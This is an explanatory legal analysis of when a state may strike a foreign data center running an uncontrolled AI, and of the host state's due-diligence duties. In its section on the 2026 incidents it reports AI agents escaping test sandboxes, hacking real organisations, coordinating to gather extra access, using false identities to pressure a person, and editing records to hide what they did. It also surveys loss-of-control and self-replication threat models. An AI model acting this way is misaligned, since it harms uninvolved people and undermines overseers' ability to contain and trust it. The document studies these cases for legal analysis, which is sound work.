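# Force against data centers abroad that host a rogue AI: the unwilling-or-unable doctrine and the host state's duty of due diligence

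## The legal question and the rules it starts from

International law limits when one state may use military force on another state's territory. It also requires each state to take reasonable steps against serious harm that starts on its own territory. Governments and courts developed both sets of rules for human conduct, such as an army crossing a border or an armed group raiding from a neighboring country. The rules are harder to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that no person, company or state controls. If such a system runs on servers in one country and kills people in another, the harmed country may want to destroy the data center that houses the servers. It may also want to hold the host country responsible for letting the harm continue.

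Those are separate legal questions. No court has ruled on either in a case involving a rogue AI, and no government appears to have published a position. Any answer has to combine settled law, rules that states still dispute, and analogies from older cases.

Three states matter throughout. The victim state is the one the AI harms or threatens, and which is considering force. The host state is where the servers are. The builder state is where a developer made the AI.

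### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, prohibits members from using or threatening force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile that hits a privately owned data center also hits the host state's territory. A state harmed by the AI therefore needs a justification for the strike, even if it has no quarrel with the host state's government.

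Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) write in *Article 51*, a chapter of a leading commentary on the UN Charter, that the Charter's ban on force has only two exceptions still in use: action by the Security Council and self-defense.

Before the Security Council acts, it must determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41. These include cutting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", a phrase wide enough to cover a data center's network links. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, it may take military action under Article 42. A decision needs nine votes from the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when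 the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but the voting rule does not require this under Chapter VII, which covers force. A permanent member that hosted the AI, or whose own company had built it, could therefore veto action against itself.

A state may use force in self-defense without the Security Council's authorization. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that other states may help the victim. A state that uses the right must report its measures to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. The force must also be necessary and proportionate. Article 51 does not specify who has to carry out the armed attack, and much of the argument about striking armed groups abroad stems from that omission.

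An armed attack is a narrower category than a use of force. On the prevailing view, which Nolte and Randelzhofer share, a state that suffers force below the level of an armed attack may use force on its own territory, respond by peaceful means or go to the Security Council, but it may not send forces across the border. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, took the same view in its *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* judgments. The rule is meant to prevent escalation, since small incidents could grow into wars if every border skirmish justified a forcible reply.

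Nolte and Randelzhofer admit that the rule may leave a victim of lesser force without full protection until the Security Council acts, which may never happen. Judge Bruno Simma, in a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, would have let states answer lower-level hostile military action with limited force. Even his view concerns military action, so it would give little help to a state whose only complaint was that an AI had stolen its data.

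### Customary international law

Much of the law on force and on state responsibility is customary international law, which is unwritten law that forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying and developing international law, set out the usual method for identifying customary rules in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). In its view, anyone who asserts a customary rule must establish the general practice and its acceptance as law separately.

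- There must be a general practice among states. It has to be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time.
- States must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Lawyers call this *opinio juris*, and mere habit does not satisfy it.

Practice includes statements as well as actions, and in some circumstances inaction. The conduct of private companies does not create custom, so an AI developer's published plan for an escaped model could not make law, although it might help explain what governments later did. Court decisions and scholarly writing are secondary aids in identifying the rules. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

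The Charter does not mention the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, the contested claim that a victim state may use force against a non-state actor in a host state that will not or cannot stop that actor. So supporters have to find the doctrine in state practice, either as custom or as an accepted reading of Article 51. Nolte and Randelzhofer argue that a new reading needs more than a few states asserting it after particular incidents, even if other states did not object immediately, clearly or in large numbers. The International Law Commission is somewhat more willing to treat silence as evidence. It says that a failure to react over time may show acceptance, provided that states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Careful lawyers can therefore disagree about what the same record of silence shows, and no such record exists yet for a rogue AI.

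### When a state is responsible

The basic rules on responsibility appear in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles that the International Law Commission drafted. The articles never became a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

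1. Some conduct, whether an action or an omission, is attributable to the state. Attribution means that the law counts the conduct as the state's own.
2. That conduct breaches an international obligation of the state.

The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that whether damage to another state is necessary depends on the obligation in question, so damage is not a general third condition. The articles set out the test for a breach and its consequences, but the duty itself has to come from a treaty or from custom.

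The word "omission" matters most for the host state. A private company that rents out servers does not normally act for the state, and an AI that has escaped its developer is even less likely to. But a government that learns of the harm and does nothing is responsible for its own omission. Whether that omission breaches an obligation depends on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonably available measures to prevent or stop serious harm to other states from its territory.

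The same test applies to the victim state. Its air force is part of the state, so any air strike the state orders meets the first condition. If neither exception to the ban on force covers the strike, it also meets the second, and the victim state has committed a wrongful act.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which surveys existing AI laws and policies, found almost universal agreement that AI systems are legal objects. Under national law, a person or company therefore has to answer for the harm an AI does, even when it "goes rogue". These rules can determine whom a hospital may sue, but they do not settle whether a state has broken international law or permit a government to use force abroad.

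### What makes an AI rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person, company or state. The idea comes from research on loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as a situation where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition is a sensible starting point for a government lawyer because more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on the report.

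The definition requires that no one control the AI and that control be difficult to regain. The first condition makes the legal problem unusual, because there is no obvious human attacker behind the harm. The second excludes less serious cases, such as a chatbot that produces threats until its developer switches it off.

Other definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", including cases where people passively give control up. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and that unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences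 follow. On that wording, an AI could qualify while its developer still had partial control. A state looking for a reason to strike would prefer the looser wording. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so lawyers cannot simply adopt a threshold from the technical literature.

Some of that literature already assumes action across borders. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against human control. For adversarial cases he proposes escalating measures, including denying the AI its computing infrastructure. He notes that countering a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or "unilateral violations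 of other nations' sovereignty", but he leaves geopolitics out of his framework. Military planning has a similar gap. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor and says that traditional defense planning focuses on humans, whether or not they act for a state.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

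Part of that assessment is now out of date. The broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the developer Anthropic found that the model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could replicate from end to end in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic also warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

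None of this amounts to a rogue AI that kills people from a foreign data center. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supported continued monitoring of the capabilities that would make them possible. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who argue that an AI's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than its ability to copy itself. The law is worth working through now because a government facing such an incident would have only hours or days to decide.

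### An invented scenario

The following scenario is invented. It gives the rules a fixed set of facts to work on.

A company in state B, the builder state, develops an AI that escapes its control. The AI copies itself onto 2,000 rented accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, in a data center campus in state H, the host state. The campus has 40,000 in all. The AI also copies itself onto 500 accelerators in state C and 500 in state D. From there it breaks into computer systems in state V, the victim state, where it disables power and hospitals and kills 30 people in four days.

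V notifies H of the AI's presence at hour 0. The campus operator could disconnect the AI within 6 hours.

The AI occupies 5 percent of the campus in H, so 95 percent of the accelerators that a large strike would destroy do not run the AI. A third of the AI's accelerators are in C and D and would keep running even if V leveled the campus.

The harm and the host state's response can each vary in three ways:

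| What varies | Variant | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to V | Data theft only | The AI steals data from V, with no outage and no deaths |
| Harm to V | Deadly outage | The AI disables power and hospitals, and 30 people die in four days |
| Harm to V | No attack yet | The AI is running in H, C and D but has not yet attacked V |
| Response of H | Disconnection | H disconnects the AI at hour 10 |
| Response of H | Lack of means | H cannot get the AI disconnected and asks for help at hour 24 |
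| Response of H | Refusal | H refuses to act at hour 24 |

The facts fit the definition of a rogue AI poorly in one respect. If the operator in H can disconnect the AI in 6 hours, regaining control there is neither impossible nor especially costly. But regaining control of every copy takes the cooperation of three governments, and one refusal could leave the AI running.

The variants also show why V's right to strike and H's responsibility need separate answers. Suppose the outage has killed 30 people and H lacks the means to stop the AI. H may have done everything due diligence required, and so have broken no obligation. Supporters of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine could still call H unable and argue that V may strike. Now suppose the AI has only stolen data and H refuses to act. H may well have breached its duty, but V would have no right to use force unless the theft counts as an armed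 attack. If V bombed the campus anyway, V would be responsible for an unlawful use of force, and H could claim reparation for the damage despite its own breach.

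## Establishing whose act it was

V's lawyers have to settle whose act the outage was before they turn to the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, because that doctrine concerns attacks by non-state actors. If the AI's conduct is legally H's own, H has attacked V, and V can rely on ordinary self-defense provided that the attack is grave enough and the force is necessary and proportionate. V does not have to show that H was unwilling or unable to stop the AI.

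If the conduct is B's, V could defend itself against B, but the servers are in H. Bombing them would still be force against a state that had not attacked anyone, so V would need a further justification.

### The rules on attribution

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles contain several routes by which conduct becomes a state's own. Four matter here:

- **Article 4:** A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services.
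- **Article 5:** It is responsible for a body outside the government that exercises governmental authority under its law, such as a private company that runs a prison, while the body acts in that role.
- **Article 8:** It is responsible for a person or group acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11:** It is responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

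Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an empowered body still counts as the state's when the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys orders.

Most of the litigation has been about what "control" means in Article 8. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped plan their operations. The International Court of Justice held that this did not make the contras' violations American acts, which would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own agents' acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

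The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). For an organized armed group, it required only "overall control", meaning that the state equips or finances the group and also helps coordinate or plan its general military activity. The state need not direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organized groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later public approval.

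The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, which had been the issue in *Tadić*, but thought it stretched a state's responsibility too far. The court found that Serbia had neither instructed nor effectively controlled the forces that committed the massacre at Srebrenica, so the genocide was not Serbia's act, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it.

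A government lawyer would therefore start with the effective control test, though an AI under a state's effective control would not be a rogue AI. The choice of test could matter if H supplied the AI with chips and a general list of enemies but could not steer or stop individual attacks. A court applying *Tadić* by analogy might attribute those attacks to H, but the International Court of Justice probably would not.

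### Applying the rules to H and B

The scenario leaves open who owns the data center and what the two governments did. The result changes with those facts:

| Facts | Relevant rule | Is the AI's attack that state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| A private operator in H rents chips to the AI | None | No |
| A state-owned cloud company in H rents chips to the AI | Articles 5 and 8 | No, if it was an ordinary commercial rental |
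| H's intelligence service directs the AI against V's power grid | Articles 4 and 8 | Yes |
| H endorses the attack and keeps the AI running to put pressure on V | Article 11 | Probably |
| A private developer in B loses control of the AI | None | No |
| B's armed forces deploy the AI and then lose control of it | Article 4, through the decision to deploy | Probably at first, less clearly as time passes |

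State ownership of the campus would not by itself make the attack H's act. The International Law Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The company's conduct is attributed to the state when the company exercises governmental authority, or when the state uses its ownership or control to bring about the particular result. Renting out computers is ordinary commerce, not an exercise of governmental authority. Even if a government ministry ran the campus, H would be responsible for what the ministry did, which was to rent out the accelerators and leave them on after V's warning. That might breach H's duty of due diligence, but it would not make the attack on V's hospitals H's act.

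Adoption under Article 11 requires more than praise or an admission that the attack happened. The leading case is *Tehran Hostages* (1980). Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and their conduct was not at first attributable to Iran. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then approved the occupation and declared that it would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah. The International Court of Justice held that this approval and the decision to prolong the occupation made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

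H's refusal to act at hour 24 would not meet that standard by itself, because H might doubt V's evidence or worry about the other customers on the campus. If H's president announced that the AI would stay online until V lifted its sanctions, the case would look much more like Tehran. H could then also be responsible for the earlier deaths, since the Commission's commentary supports giving retroactive effect to an unequivocal and unqualified adoption.

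The military case is harder, because the articles assume that a human did something. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can be responsible for a harmful outcome only if it originates in a human act or omission. For a weapon that runs autonomously once activated, she focuses on the officials who chose to deploy it and set its limits, since the operator may have no real chance to intervene. Those officials are organs of the state, so the resulting violation can be attributed to the state.

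On that reasoning, B could not escape responsibility just because nobody ordered what its military AI did. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, similarly argues that a state that deploys an AI for cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. His example is Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. B could try to plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when events beyond its control make it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. But a state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a military that released a self-copying AI would struggle to show that it had done neither.

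### Whether an AI can act for no one

One view is that an AI is always someone's tool. Boutin writes that wrongful conduct involving AI can "still and always be traced back to human choices", including choices about design, purchase and deployment. She concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility. This view is attractive in practice because a government could otherwise avoid responsibility by giving its weapons more autonomy.

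The opposing view is that an AI may act for no one. Boutin herself allows for this with future systems that evolve and behave beyond human control, whose link to human conduct might be too weak for attribution. One solution would be to treat the AI as an agent of the state under Article 8, but she finds this problematic because it implies that an AI can be an independent agent and indirectly supports giving it legal personality.

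The first view is persuasive for a state's own weapons, but less so for an escaped commercial model. People built every such model, but in most cases they worked for a company. B does not gain control over an attack by licensing the company, taxing it or buying its products. So even if the AI is the company's tool, its attack is not attributable to any state.

The time since the escape also matters. Suppose B's military loses control of an AI, which attacks V an hour later while still pursuing its assigned mission. B's decision to deploy it is still an obvious cause of the attack. If the AI spends a year copying itself and then attacks V for reasons nobody can connect to the mission, B's responsibility is far more doubtful. No court has said where attribution would end.

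### The incidents of 2026

The closest real cases come from tests of AI models' hacking skills, and the escape by OpenAI's models in July was one of several. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on difficult test problems looked for answers outside the tests. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, divided up the work and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access that might help the group. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

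Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions by its Claude models into three organizations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Another recognized that its target was a real company and carried on, while a third stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

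Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and took a harsher view, finding that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. Investigators trying to establish an AI's purpose after an attack would face the same problem if they relied on the AI's own account.

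Meta and Google had similar cases. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Meta confirmed its case on August 5. The article attributed that breach, too, to a configuration error. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May during a test by the security firm Irregular, apparently without retrieving any information. Irregular was also the testing partner in the Meta case and in Anthropic's first three cases.

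The public accounts rarely show whether an intrusion crossed a border. OpenAI and Anthropic did not say which countries the affected servers were in, and *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) described Meta's victim as unidentified. Outside researchers uncovered the most likely cross-border case. OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site in May to share test answers, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But the site's servers may have been outside Germany.

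These incidents fit the tool view better than the opposing one. Companies started every test, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks in its own cases, although OpenAI's agents strayed further from their assigned tasks. But none of the companies was acting as an organ of a state, and nothing in their accounts suggests that a government directed the intrusions.

The case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is different because the tester was part of a government, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test between two sets of simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst incident, an agent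 invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's staff had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped. Those choices were the conduct of a state organ, so Article 4 covers them. It is less certain that the agents' deception was also a British act, because Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities that exceed their authority, and a court would have to extend it to software.

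Attributing the agents' acts to the United Kingdom would not be enough to establish a case against it. AISI did not say which countries the affected people were in, and another state would have to identify an obligation that the agents' failed attempts had breached. States disagree about whether a cyber intrusion short of force or coercion breaches a rule of sovereignty. The United Kingdom has long argued that no such separate rule exists.

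No government appears to have publicly raised state responsibility over any of these incidents. In the United States, the argument has been about domestic law. Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) described congressional inquiries and doubts about whether prosecutors could prove a crime. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler analyzed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases mainly in terms of contracts, computer-trespass statutes and evidence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for now.

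Little can be inferred from that silence, because the harm was small and states may have spoken privately or not known that they had grounds for complaint.

### When nobody knows who did it

A deadly attack would force a government to choose a response before it knew who or what was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that tested this situation. RAND ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with current and former US officials, RAND analysts and outside researchers playing members of the National Security Council's top committee.

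In the first round, the players faced a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. They did not know who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted different responses depending on who was responsible for the attack, and those responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China and mobilized against it could lose the partner it needed to contain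 the AI.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. V could immediately isolate those on its own territory, but for those in H it would need H's cooperation or a legal basis for acting without it. The exercise shows how officials and analysts reasoned under pressure, not what any government believes the law permits. The organizers also made the players' task easier by telling them after a week who was responsible.

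Real investigations may take longer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI publicly connected it to its own models on July 21. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. In the first three incidents, the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The developers solved these cases with access to their own models' logs. V would have no such access unless B or the developer helped, and in the scenario 30 people die in four days.

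The AI may also tamper with the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler noted that the AISI agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. The agent also used an anonymity network and false identities. An AI with those abilities could leave traces that pointed to H's intelligence service, or that service could disguise its own operation as the work of a rogue AI.

### How much proof V needs

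A state that claims self-defense has to prove the facts behind it. The United States destroyed Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. It also found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine insufficient, calling it "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

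The Court did not define the standard it was applying, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized it for this in her separate opinion. In *Bosnian Genocide*, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and applied the same standard to attribution. An accusation that H deliberately shut down hospitals would be grave, but the Court set that standard in a case about genocide and might not require it in one about self-defense.

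*Corfu Channel* (1949) could give V some help. The Court allowed a victim more room to rely on inference when the direct evidence lies within another state's exclusive control, and H controls access to the campus and its records. But the Court also held that a state's control of territory does not by itself prove that the state committed or even knew of a wrongful act there, so showing that the AI runs in H would not prove that its acts were H's.

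Courts apply these standards, often years later, but V has to decide within days, and neither the UN Charter nor the 2001 articles specify how careful V must be. Under a strict reading of Article 51, a state may use force in self-defense only if an armed attack really occurred, so a mistaken strike is unlawful however reasonable the mistake. Under a more lenient reading, an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach.

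There is little state practice on whether a mistake can excuse the use of force. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, seemed to agree in that case. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported a narrow excuse for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time for deliberation. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations, would judge a state's decision by the information available when it acted.

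A duty to act in good faith and with objectively reasonable care suits this kind of evidence best. Under that standard, V could not rely on the first technical report alone. It should ask H and the developer in B for their records, look for signs that someone planted the evidence, and confirm that the AI is still on the campus. If V used its own AI system to trace the attack, it should be able to show that it had tested the system, including how well it resists deception.

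V's strike would also be harder to excuse than the one in the *Vincennes* case. The ship's crew had minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft, but V would be planning an attack on a fixed building, with time to notify H and wait for a reply. The narrow excuse for instant reactions would therefore probably not apply.

### If V is wrong

Suppose V destroys the campus because it believes H's intelligence service ran the AI, and later learns that no state did. On the strict reading, V has used force unlawfully against H and owes full reparation. If the strike was grave enough to count as an armed attack, H might have had a right to use force in self-defense while the attack continued. On the more forgiving reading, V may have committed no breach if its belief was reasonable, but lawyers disagree about whether it would still owe compensation for the damage. After the *Vincennes* case, the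 United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.

V might switch to the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, since the AI was attacking from H. That argument would be stronger if V had given H a real chance to disconnect the AI. In the scenario, V notified H at hour 0 and the operator needed only 6 hours. If V had struck at hour 5, treating the notice as a formality because it already regarded H as the attacker, it would have trouble showing that H was unwilling or unable to act.

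The argument would fail if the AI was not on the campus. Neither theory allows V to bomb a data center that had no part in the attack, and V could argue only that its mistake was reasonable.

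## Deciding whether the AI's conduct is an armed attack

Once V's lawyers conclude that no state was behind the outage, they must decide whether it was an armed attack. If it was not, V has no right of self-defense, and the unwilling-or-unable doctrine does not create one. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, treats an armed attack by the non-state actor as a precondition of the doctrine. States disagree about whether a non-state actor can trigger the right of self-defense, but V can assess the gravity of the harm before it takes a side.

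### Scale and effects

The threshold comes from *Nicaragua*, in which the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms of the use of force". The Court held that when a state sends armed bands across a border, their operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify. The Court set no minimum number of deaths or level of damage.

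Later decisions do not set a numerical threshold either. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died.

The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and holds that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveyed governments' published positions on cyber operations and found no other state that had publicly taken this view of them, so V would be unwise to rely on it.

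The survey found more agreement on other points. States accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack, depending on its consequences, and that the victim may respond with conventional weapons if the response is necessary and proportionate. Australia, Germany and the Netherlands count a cyber operation as an armed attack if a bombing that did the same harm would be one. In applying the test of scale and effects, the African Union's 55 members judge scale by how long the attack lasted, what and where the targets were, and which weapons the attacker used. They judge effects by the extent of the damage.

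*Tallinn Manual 2.0* contains the same test, and Schmitt and Pakkam observe that governments have tended to rely on the manual. Schmitt was the manual's general editor, so their survey is not an independent check on it, but the government statements they quote are public.

### Which consequences count

Governments agree that causing deaths or physical destruction can amount to an armed attack. They are less sure whether merely making systems stop working can, and most have avoided the question of economic harm.

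| Consequence of the cyber operation | What governments have said |
|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or physical destruction | Can qualify if grave enough. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and costs lives. Norway's is one that crashes an aircraft. |
| Critical systems stop working, without deaths or physical damage | Ireland, Italy and Singapore accept that this can qualify. Singapore refers to a sustained, long-term outage. France is doubtful when the effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands sees no international consensus. |
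| Economic damage alone | France says that considerable damage can qualify. Finland says that the question needs more thought. No state has ruled it out. |

The data theft would probably not qualify as an armed attack, because nothing stopped working and nobody was hurt. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* places cyber theft and intelligence gathering below the threshold. V could try to rely on the French position on economic damage, but that position covers consequences that could paralyze large parts of a country's activity. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein doubted that purely financial losses would be enough, although he thought the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure came close to collapse.

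The deadly outage would probably qualify as an armed attack. If an enemy air force had bombed the same hospitals and substations and killed 30 people, few lawyers would call it a "frontier incident", the term for a use of force too minor to be an armed attack.

H's best reply would be that cutting the power does not itself kill patients, who die because a backup generator fails or an ambulance has to drive to a hospital farther away. *Elements of ‘Use of Force’*, a book chapter on the UN Charter's ban on force, argues that an act is a use of force only if physical harm follows from it without intermediate steps. On that view, an operation against an electricity grid is not a use of force, even though patients may die when a hospital loses power. An operation that is not a use of force cannot be an armed attack.

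The Tallinn experts were less strict and counted every reasonably foreseeable consequence. If an attacker disrupts a water treatment plant, for instance, they would count the people who fall ill from drinking the water. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, also prefers foreseeability, because requiring directness leaves out indirect harm that a state could have predicted. His article concerns the ban on force, not the armed-attack threshold, but the objection applies to both. Most physical harm from cyber operations is indirect, so a strict rule would exclude most of it.

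V's case is stronger because the AI disabled hospital systems as well as the grid. V should still record how each person died, because the comparison with a bombing would be much weaker if the outage caused only six of the 30 deaths.

If the same outage had killed nobody, its status as an armed attack would be disputed. Four days may be too short to meet Singapore's standard, and France might consider the effects reversible once power was restored. State practice also gives V's claim little support. When North Korea disrupted GPS signals in South Korea, South Korea complained to the Security Council of a provocation and a threat to its security but did not invoke self-defense.

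The legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó have proposed a test for when an operation that does no immediate physical harm counts as an armed attack. The operation must prevent the targeted state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or clearly aim to do so, and its effects must be hard to reverse. It must also be attributable to a state or an organized armed group. A rogue AI would meet the last condition only if lawyers were willing to call it an organized armed group.

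### Adding small incidents together

An AI might cause 50 short outages instead of one long one, and perhaps none would reach the threshold alone. V would then want to count them together, which lawyers call the accumulation of events. The International Court of Justice has left room for this. In *Nicaragua* it considered whether incursions might amount to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and in *Oil Platforms* it found that a series of incidents fell short "even taken cumulatively".

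The Tallinn experts would combine related incidents carried out by the same attacker, or by several attackers acting in concert, when judging whether they amount to an armed attack. France and Singapore agree. NATO's members declared in 2023 that a cumulative set of malicious cyber activities could amount to an armed attack.

It is unclear how the common-attacker condition applies to an AI that runs as many copies. If the copies in H, C and D exchange information and divide up targets, as OpenAI's agents did, V can reasonably say they act in concert. If the copies have stopped communicating and attack different targets for unrelated reasons, their common origin is a weak basis for treating them as one attacker.

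The answer could determine whether V has any case for striking the campus in H. Suppose the copies in C caused the deadly outage while those in H only stole data. V could then use the deaths to justify a strike in H only if it could show that the copies were working together.

Even a thousand data thefts do not add up to an armed attack unless their combined consequences are of the kind an armed attack requires.

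### When an attack is imminent

In the third variant, the AI has not yet attacked V. Article 51 refers to cases in which an armed attack "occurs", but most governments that have addressed the point accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The African Union's members, however, call the question controversial and favor a restrictive reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

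The traditional standard for imminence comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to carry men and supplies to an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed into New York at night, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it drifting toward the falls. The raid killed at least one American.

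Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the principle and argued that the raid met it.

The facts resemble V's situation in some ways. The rebels were a private group, the ship was private property, and the country where it was moored had not stopped them. But the rebels had already begun fighting, so some scholars doubt that the case concerned a future attack. It also happened more than a century before the UN Charter, when states had far more freedom to go to war.

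Most of the Tallinn experts thought Webster's formula would usually not work for cyber operations, which can do their damage within seconds of launch. They preferred a test that scholars developed after the September 11 attacks. Under this test, a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has adopted the test, and the United States has supported it outside the cyber context.

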